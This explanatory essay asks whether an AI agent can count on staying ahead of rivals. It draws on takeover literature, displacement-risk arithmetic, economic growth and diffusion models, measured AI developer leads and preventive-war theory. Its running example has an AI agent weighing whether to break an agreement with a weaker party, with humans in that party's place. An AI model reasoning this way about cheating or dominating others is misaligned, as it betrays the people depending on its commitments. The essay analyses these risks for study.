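# Can an AI agent count on staying more capable than its rivals?

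## What does it mean for an agent to rely on staying ahead?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by making plans and carrying them out, often with little supervision. Much writing on the risks of advanced AI concerns an agent that has become more capable than every other agent, human or artificial. How such an agent should treat the others depends in part on how long it can expect to stay ahead.

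Suppose an agent, A, is ahead of all others and has agreed to leave a tenth of its computing capacity to a weaker agent, B, which has no means of enforcing the agreement. If nobody ever overtakes A, then A does better by breaking the agreement, because it gets the tenth back and nothing bad follows. But if B is the stronger agent thirty years later and has kept a record of the breach, A might lose much more than a tenth. In that case, A benefits from breaking the agreement only if it stays ahead for good. Breaking it would then be an example of *reliance on advantage*, which means following a plan that benefits the agent only if it is still ahead later.

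The example assumes that a new leader would penalize A for cheating B. But a new leader might not care what A did to B, or might treat A badly whatever A did. We discuss later whether the chance of losing the lead gives A a reason to behave well. That question matters to people too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts humans in B's place. First, we consider what A has to believe about the future in order to cheat.

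### Capability, power and rank

*Capability* means being able to do things such as design a chip, find a flaw in software, plan a campaign or persuade someone. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, singles out tasks such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion, which give significant power in today's world to whoever performs them at an advanced level.

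Power itself is harder to define. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to model an agent that has, at each point, a set of gambles over final outcomes still open to it. Tarsney proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. A shipping fleet and a television network make different futures possible, and which gives its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to happen. On this account, power-seeking is a better guide to an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

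An agent's power also depends on how well the other players play. Jacob Stavrianos, writing up research mentored by Alex Turner, defines a player's power as the best reward the player could expect, averaged over the goals it might have, given how the others behave. Two beginners at chess both have plenty of power in this sense, because either could win easily by playing well against the other's blunders. As both improve, they stop blundering and lose some of this power. Stavrianos proves a general version of this for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' power adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when everyone is already playing a best response to everyone else. Constant-sum games are an extreme case, since in other games A and B could both gain from trade.

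Chess ratings show the same thing with numbers. Under the Elo system a player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

If A has an Elo rating of 2000 and B has a rating of 1800, A's expected score is about 76%. If A then gains 200 points while B gains 600, A's expected score drops to about 24%, even though A is a much better player than before.

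*Relative capability advantage* is one agent's superiority over others in the abilities that decide conflicts and bargains between them. An agent can improve every year and still fall in rank if its rivals improve faster. The world's best theorem prover has no such advantage over a rival if proving theorems doesn't affect their conflicts or bargains. Even rank is a simplification, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, in which case no agent is simply ahead.

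Drexler (2019), in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes *supercapabilities* from *superpowers*. Supercapabilities are abilities that are enormous by present standards. Superpowers, a term Drexler takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, are abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. A world could have many supercapable systems and no superpowers. An agent could also lose a superpower without getting worse at anything, if the rest of civilization improved enough.

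Carlsmith's discussion of how AI systems and humans would compete for power starts from a similar thought. Whether a bid for power succeeds depends on the system's absolute capability and on the constraints and opposition it meets. For example, a system may be very skilled at hacking in absolute terms, but it still has to beat the defenses of its own time, which other AI systems may well have helped to build. A system that far outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform the best human organizations using the best technology. To get further ahead, it may need hardware, money, experiments that take time, and perhaps factories that people would notice.

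Carlsmith does not conclude from this that humans would be safe. Copies of one system might coordinate much better than any human group, and many systems could together push humans aside without any one of them ruling the world. But a system can be better than the best humans and still be far from able to win.

### A large lead and a lasting lead

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the standard term for the most extreme kind of lead, a *decisive strategic advantage*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition of it as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination".

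Such an advantage might lead to a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a machine or a tyrant, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

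A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, while a singleton is a way the world might be arranged, so an agent can have the advantage and never use it to create a singleton. The usual example is the United States in the 1940s, when it had the only atomic bombs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarizes Bostrom's argument, gives one reason to expect an AI to hesitate less: humans are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and a machine might not be.

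A's plan to cheat B depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false while the other is true. The first is that A's lead will last, because B can retaliate whenever it ends. The second is that the lead is big enough to decide conflicts, because otherwise B can retaliate while A is still ahead.

The American atomic monopoly was a large lead that did not last. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both sides knew the period would be short, because the Soviet program was under way with help from spies. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll.

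Even this lead may not have been decisive. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. These are forum comments, not historical research, but if people cannot agree on whether a past lead was decisive, A should not be too sure that its own lead is.

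An agent can also keep its lead without gaining control over its rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of nuclear retaliation. If a country can absorb the worst possible attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, the attacker may stay superior for decades without being able to dictate terms. To be decisive, an advantage would have to take away the victim's ability or will to retaliate, or make retaliation harmless.

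The size of a lead and how long it lasts affect each other. Bostrom says that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, so a big enough lead might last. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones, and notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

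Researchers disagree about whether AI would give anyone a lead this large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to build human-level AI would dominate completely. Otherwise, the losers could at least hold out together, and they might eventually catch up. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities escalate extremely fast. But somewhat weaker AIs would already have reshaped the world by the time that agent arrived. Some of them would be working on security and oversight for the same developer, and agents at other projects would probably be improving quickly too. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much superintelligence would help against large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better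 than humans.

### Who could end the lead

A *challenger* is any agent or group that could end A's advantage. An outside rival might improve faster than A does, or steal what A knows. Agents too weak to match A alone might form a coalition. A's own copies might come to want different things from A. Subordinates, the systems that do A's work for it, might use the machinery they run to turn against it. A successor, possibly built by A, might be more capable. Some stronger agent may already exist where A cannot see it, in which case A was never ahead.

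In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo reports often hearing that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that coalitions will form to offset the leader's technology. Kokotajlo is not convinced that this rules out a decisive advantage for the leader.

### How the risk adds up

Each challenger may have little chance of success in any one year, but A has to get through all the years. Let h be the *displacement risk*, the probability that A loses its lead in a given year, and suppose h never changes. A keeps its lead through the first year with probability 1 − h, through the second with the same probability again, and so on. The probability that A is still ahead after T years is therefore

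S(T) = (1 − h)^T

If A has a 2% chance of losing its lead each year, the probability that it keeps the lead for 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The probability falls to 50% after about 34 years.

| Yearly risk | Still ahead after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

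Several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose A faces five independent sources of displacement, perhaps one for each kind of challenger, and each carries a risk of 1% a year. The probability that A escapes all five every year for 50 years is 0.99^250, or about 8%. To be 90% sure of leading for 50 years, an agent must keep its total risk to about 0.21% a year. Split evenly over five sources, that is roughly one chance in 2,400 per source each year.

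These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured h for an AI agent, and the arithmetic assumes independence and a constant h, both of which are open to dispute.

A's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether the five sources of risk are independent. A single theft of A's secrets might arm a rival, encourage a coalition and help a disloyal copy all at once. If the five only ever occurred together, the total risk would stay at 1% a year and A would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years instead of 8%. Dependence can also increase the risk over time, since a failed attack by one challenger may leave A weaker against the next.

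The nearest thing to data on whether h is constant comes from human history, and it is mixed. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, examined 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found that their lifetimes fit an exponential curve, as they would under a constant risk. The mean lifetime was 298 years, which implies a risk of about 0.34% a year. At that risk the median should be about 207 years, and the actual median was 210. If that is right, an empire five centuries old is no safer than a new one. Ciliberti connects this with the "Red Queen" effect, in which competitors keep adapting to one another. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found a similar pattern for individual rulers. The reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of 10 years, or a risk of nearly 7% a year.

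Other studies have reached different conclusions. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. It used a larger sample of 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, found that in some countries the risk is high for a new regime, falls for a while, and then becomes high again. For firms, *The mortality of companies* (2015) lists competing hypotheses, including that risk rises as firms accumulate rules and stale relationships, and that it stays roughly constant with age.

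A's prospects can't be inferred from these numbers, because they measure how long states and rulers lasted, not how long they stayed first. Venice lasted more than a thousand years but wasn't the world's leading power for most of them. Even for empires, then, the risk of losing first place is probably higher than 0.34% a year. Empires also differ from AI agents in that no empire could copy itself or redesign its own mind. The history does show that age alone is weak evidence of safety.

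A does not know its own h either, and this uncertainty makes its chance of lasting higher than the average h would suggest. Suppose A thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Its chance of lasting 50 years is the average of the two survival probabilities, 95% and 8%, or about 51%. A constant risk of 2.55%, the average of the two values of h, would give only 27%. The chance of lasting a very long time comes almost entirely from the possibility that h is tiny, or that it falls toward zero as A entrenches itself, which any argument for permanent dominance has to establish.

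A's own actions also affect h. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent optimizing alone among other agents that adapt will undermine itself, because its actions change the conditions it planned for. If A breaks its agreement with B, other agents learn that A may not keep its agreements, and some of them may start looking for allies. A would then face a higher h than the one it used when it decided that cheating was safe.

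## Does a lead over rivals grow or shrink?

The risk that an outside rival displaces A depends on whether A's lead grows or shrinks. If the lead grows every year, catching up gets harder and h may fall toward zero, but if it shrinks, h rises until a rival overtakes A. Most writing on this question concerns companies and countries, but much of the reasoning applies to any agent that does its own research and can keep secrets.

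A leader can use its better technology to make further progress faster, which widens the gap. The gap narrows through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge to others by sale, copying, leaks or theft, because followers can skip work that the leader had to do. Disagreements about whether leads last are usually about which effect is stronger.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo estimates at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI progress is gradual and shared among many projects. Those conditions seem to make a decisive lead less likely. Kokotajlo takes them from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who pictures a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster.

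Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In Elo terms, the gap would have been at least 400 points, which gives the stronger side about a 90% chance of winning. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead (under four months) when it is 100 times faster.

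The 30-year figure is based on great powers, which already make up a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. When a reader raised this objection, Kokotajlo cited Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later.

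In Kokotajlo's toy model, one project can get far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because each project can use all the public ideas but only its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of its rivals has 80. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,080, even though the rivals together have many more secrets than the leader. If having more ideas makes research faster, the leader adds to its secrets more quickly than any rival, and the gap widens.

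This works only if the leader can keep its secrets. England tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks one company can keep secrets better than an entire economy, and would only have to keep them for a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb.

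### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo noticed a serious mistake in it, which he later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the *clock-time lead*, which is how long the follower would need to get to where the leader is now.

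Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If both accelerate at 2 meters per second squared, the first car is 21 meters ahead five seconds after it sets off, and 51 meters ahead after ten.

These cars represent projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves. More realistically, a leading project might make 10% of its new discoveries itself and get the other 90% from public research, which its rivals can also read. Kokotajlo likens this public research to a strong wind that supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time by which the second car trails the first shrinks dramatically.

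Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival acquires 50 ideas a year. The leader is two years ahead. If general progress then speeds up tenfold and the number of ideas the rival lacks doubles, the rival needs 200 ideas but acquires 500 a year, so the lead shrinks to about five months.

Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a 3-year lead through a period of fast progress would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. This overturned the essay's main argument, but not the claim that a decisive lead is possible. Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead would be decisive when progress is fast, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. Kokotajlo also thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead.

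Clock time may not be the right measure of a lead. One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If A can win a war in a week, the outcome depends on how much better A's weapons are during that week, not on how many months its rival would need to build the same ones. Clock time matters more if A needs a year to turn its advantage into control, because a rival six months behind will have the weapons A started with before A has finished.

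### What hoarding costs

Christiano objected to Kokotajlo's original essay that a project gives up revenue when it keeps its discoveries to itself. Companies let others use their technology because customers pay for it, and that money funds more research. A project that sells nothing has less to spend on computing power, so it falls behind competitors that sell. And if its technology made it vastly more productive than everyone else, it could have grown just as well by selling products.

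Kokotajlo replied that projects can survive for years on other people's money. At the time, the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. But outside funding may not be enough in a boom. Suppose an investor can pay for a tenth of the world's AI research, and its total cost doubles every year. After three years, the same money would pay for only an eightieth of it.

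Kokotajlo accepted that a hoarding project's lead would shrink along with its share of the funding. But a government could avoid this by taxing the booming economy and spending the revenue on a secret project. A company might also sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. So how much secrecy sets back an agent like A depends on whether it can earn money without teaching its customers how to replace it.

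### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

Christiano did agree that a major power might pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone.

Economic growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, and two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. Economies could then invest their output in more artificial labor, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow at faster rates. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

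Davidson illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic growth curve:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the time elapsed, and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current size. Suppose k is 0.1, and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. The larger one initially grows at 20% a year and the smaller at 10%.

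| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy becomes infinite in year 5, so the formula can only describe growth until it meets some physical limit.

The clock-time lead in this example stays at five years. The smaller economy reaches size 2, where the larger one began, in year 5, and if nothing interferes it then follows the same path five years late. As with Kokotajlo's two identical cars, the distance grows while the delay stays fixed. When the leader reaches a limit and stops growing, the follower gets there five years later. For this reason, Davidson accepts that a purely technological lead would be temporary, unless the leader used it to claim something lasting, such as resources in space.

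The curve also ignores trade between countries, which makes a group of trading partners grow more like one large economy. The US produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded freely with each other but not with the US. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country might pass this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies already produce more than half, though members of this bloc might worry that some of them would later outgrow the others.

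Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced computer chips takes many steps in many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate the missing steps itself. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. But a country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterward, and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. If its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. The country could also break away gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

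### How fast can followers copy?

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than the other objections. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the US during parts of the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing how performance rose with computing time, which made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

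A government that wanted to stop its technology from spreading would have to restrain its own companies. Suppose US companies have the best AI, while German companies have factories, machines and skilled workers. The AI is most valuable when combined with the factories, so US companies will compete to sell it to German ones, and German factories will make many of the resulting robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. It is unclear whether any country would make that effort.

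Kokotajlo answered that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If the leader's technology improves 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then the product will be obsolete. Spying would also get harder if no one but AI systems in a data center knew the important secrets.

Davidson replied that the copiers would have advanced AI too, so if AI makes it 100 times faster to design something from scratch, it should also make copying about 100 times faster, since a copier does the same kind of work with more clues. The two turned out to be imagining different situations. Davidson was assuming that the followers' AI was nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming that the leader was several months ahead at a time when progress was extremely fast.

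If progress ran at 100 times the normal rate, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of normal progress, and an AI that far behind might copy too slowly to help its owners catch up. Davidson agreed that this was plausible. But if the burst of software progress ended while factories and robots still took years to build, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's and have time to use it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly a leader could turn better software into physical industry.

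A single company coordinates more easily than a country, so it could guard its technology better, and an AI agent may resemble a company in this respect. The main obstacle for a company is that it would need a great deal of physical capital. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. At one doubling a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would need more than eight years, and its monopoly would probably be over by then. Davidson considers such a takeover unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and has since said that more advanced AI might make the faster doubling easier to achieve.

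### A model with both feedback and diffusion

Sytsma (2026) models feedback and diffusion together in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation report. A bloc has a *decisive economic advantage* if feedback within the economy turns its early lead into ever wider gaps in productivity and income that the follower can't close soon enough to matter. Sytsma does not assume that the leader could use this advantage to coerce anyone.

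The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc. It measures them in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. In the simplest version, each bloc has all the hardware it needs and investment responds quickly to new opportunities. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations describe the competition:

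yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δx | The gap in the quality of the two blocs' technology |
| Δz | The gap in deployment, or how widely each bloc uses AI |
| λx | How the quality gap affects its own growth: negative if diffusion closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it |
| λz | How the deployment gap affects its own growth, which Sytsma assumes is always negative |
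| β | How much a lead in deployment improves quality, because using AI produces experience and data |
| ρ | How much a lead in quality increases deployment |

If λx is positive, self-improvement widens the gap whatever the other values are. If λx is negative, the gap can still widen, provided that

βρ > λxλz

Better technology and wider use reinforce each other. The left side measures the strength of this loop, and the right side measures the strength of diffusion and the other forces that close the gaps.

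For example, let λx and λz both be −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by nearly a fifth every year if nothing added to it. Let the leader start 0.5 ahead in both quality and deployment, which gives it about 2.7 times the follower's income. In the diverging case, β and ρ are both 0.3, so βρ (0.09) is greater than λxλz (0.04). At first, the quality gap loses 0.1 a year to diffusion but gains 0.15 from deployment. The deployment gap loses and gains the same amounts, so both gaps grow at 10% a year. The leader has about 15 times the follower's income after ten years and 100 times after a little over 15 years.

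In the converging case, β and ρ are both 0.1 and everything else is the same. βρ is then 0.01, less than 0.04. Each gap still loses 0.1 a year at first but gains back only 0.05. After ten years, the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's income. Neither example involves runaway self-improvement, and the follower copies the leader equally fast in both.

A shortage of chips or data centers might seem to help the follower, because the leader can't use more AI than its hardware can run. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which allows it to use more AI, improve its technology and earn still more. With fast investment, this loop can widen the gap if

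βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ is how strongly a lead in income speeds up hardware growth, and λh is how the hardware gap affects its own growth. Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 0.3. With μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap widens. If μ is only 0.03, the left side falls to 0.009 and the right side rises to 0.034, so the gap closes.

### What the simulations found

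Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the two blocs over 20 years with random values. Each value was drawn independently from a range, with every value equally likely. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its initial advantages faded, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Sytsma ran each of the eight combinations 500 times.

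| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on whether the gap eventually closed. Results in the middle group were much less extreme than in the last one, with the leader's income on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

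The table suggests that a lead will probably grow, but this result depends heavily on the range for λx. Because that range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, about five runs in eight assumed runaway self-improvement from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, 80 got there by reinvesting in hardware, and only 2 did so through the loop between quality and deployment alone. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only about 5% developed an extreme gap, and in most the gap closed.

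The upper end of the range rests mostly on assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, which means it doubles every six months. Sytsma then assumes that automated research makes this four times faster, that half of software progress counts toward the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after diffusion. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If only a twentieth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the runs would have a positive λx. So the simulations don't settle the argument between Davidson and Kokotajlo about copying, because their main result depends on how much copying Sytsma assumes.

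Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. One policy combined strict controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 6.2% of the runs with runaway self-improvement and 67.5% of the others. At full strength, it did so in 11.5% and 92.8%. A milder policy, which restricted where the leader could deploy its AI, prevented the gap in at most 0.8% of runaway runs and 19.3% of the others. The figures for runs without runaway self-improvement are based on only about 80 cases. Acting earlier helped, but even an early, forceful version of the stricter policy prevented the gap in only about a quarter of runaway runs.

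Sytsma says the results are not forecasts. The values of β and ρ have no empirical precedent. In the model, AI can replace human labor perfectly, nobody loses control of it, other countries do not form alliances, and the parameters stay constant for 20 years. If the follower's efforts to catch up intensified as the gap grew, some gaps that widen forever in the model would level off at a very large size. Sytsma also does not claim that a decisive economic advantage is permanent, since the conditions that produced it could change.

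### Measured leads

Leads between AI developers have been a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many capability tests to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter standard that required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one.

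Epoch's figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the lag has grown slightly if it has changed at all. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

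AISI and CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, both examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Comparisons between the US and China give similar results. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap may have narrowed since that estimate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looked at Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot published those results itself, and developers can choose tests that suit their models.

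A lead can look large or small depending on the units. Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but a small difference in scores can take months to close. A lag of only a few months can also come with a larger gap in scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

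Epoch AI's numbers also illustrate Kokotajlo's correction. The gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points on Epoch's index in early 2026. According to Epoch, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year, so 8 points would have taken them 16 months.

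These measurements confirm Kokotajlo's claim that leads of 0.3 years or more are common. But Kokotajlo also estimates that a decisive lead would have to last about three years if progress were 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and the average Chinese lag is about a fifth of that. Leads also show no clear sign of growing as they do in Sytsma's diverging runs. The measurements are weak evidence about the future, though, because Davidson and Sytsma describe economies in which AI does most of the work.

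The true gaps may also be larger than the measured ones. Epoch notes that leading developers do not always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Test scores also leave out hardware. The US and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips, and Davidson sees these restrictions as a possible first step toward outgrowing authoritarian countries.

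### Who is in the lead?

How long a lead lasts also depends on whether it belongs to a model, a developer or a country. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the US. No American developer has led throughout, and individual models have led only briefly.

At least seven models held first place in Epoch AI's scores during the 294 days from August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to May 28, 2026. None held it longer than GPT-5, which led for 103 days. OpenAI had the top model on all but 37 days, which fell in two spells when Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were ahead. Some of these changes may be noise, since the leading models were often less than a point apart and the margins of error were several points wide.

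The leader may have changed again soon afterwards. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index. By June 17, according to yaroslavvb's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index, but the two indexes use different sets of tests.

If A is a single model, this record suggests it will lead for a few weeks or months. A's developer might stay ahead for longer, but partly by replacing A with a better model. That helps A only if the replacement has the same goals or keeps A's agreements. A national lead helps A even less, because the model that overtakes A may come from another company in the same country.

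## What do rivals do when they expect to fall behind?

A rival that is falling further behind can copy the leader, restrict the leader's supply of chips, or attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war, and the growth models in the previous section don't include it.

Preventive war is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting. They may still fight because of a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

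### A deal that both sides want and can't make

Suppose A is ahead in research, but a rival, R, still has more weapons and factories. In each of two periods they divide a prize worth 1, such as a year's output of computer chips. If they fought now, R's chance of winning would be 0.7. By the second period A's research will have produced better weapons, and R's chance will be 0.3. The winner of a war takes all the remaining prizes, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting.

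If R attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.05, or 1.35. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, R could expect only 0.3 − 0.05, or 0.25, from a war, so A needs to concede only 0.25 to keep the peace. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.25, or 1.25, to R.

| Outcome | R gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Peace, and A later concedes the minimum | 1.25 | 0.75 |
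| Peace, and A later concedes 0.4 as promised | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Both sides would do better if A kept a promise to give R 0.4 than if they fought now. But in the second period, A can get 0.6 by keeping the promise, 0.65 by fighting, or 0.75 by offering R the minimum. R can foresee that A would break the promise, so it attacks now, and A ends up with 0.55.

R might try to prevent this by threatening to fight in the second period unless A keeps its word. The threat isn't believable, because by then a war would be worth only 0.25 to R. Even if A believed it, A would never concede more than 0.35, since it could get the other 0.65 by fighting. R would then have at most 1.35 in total, the same as it can get from a war now.

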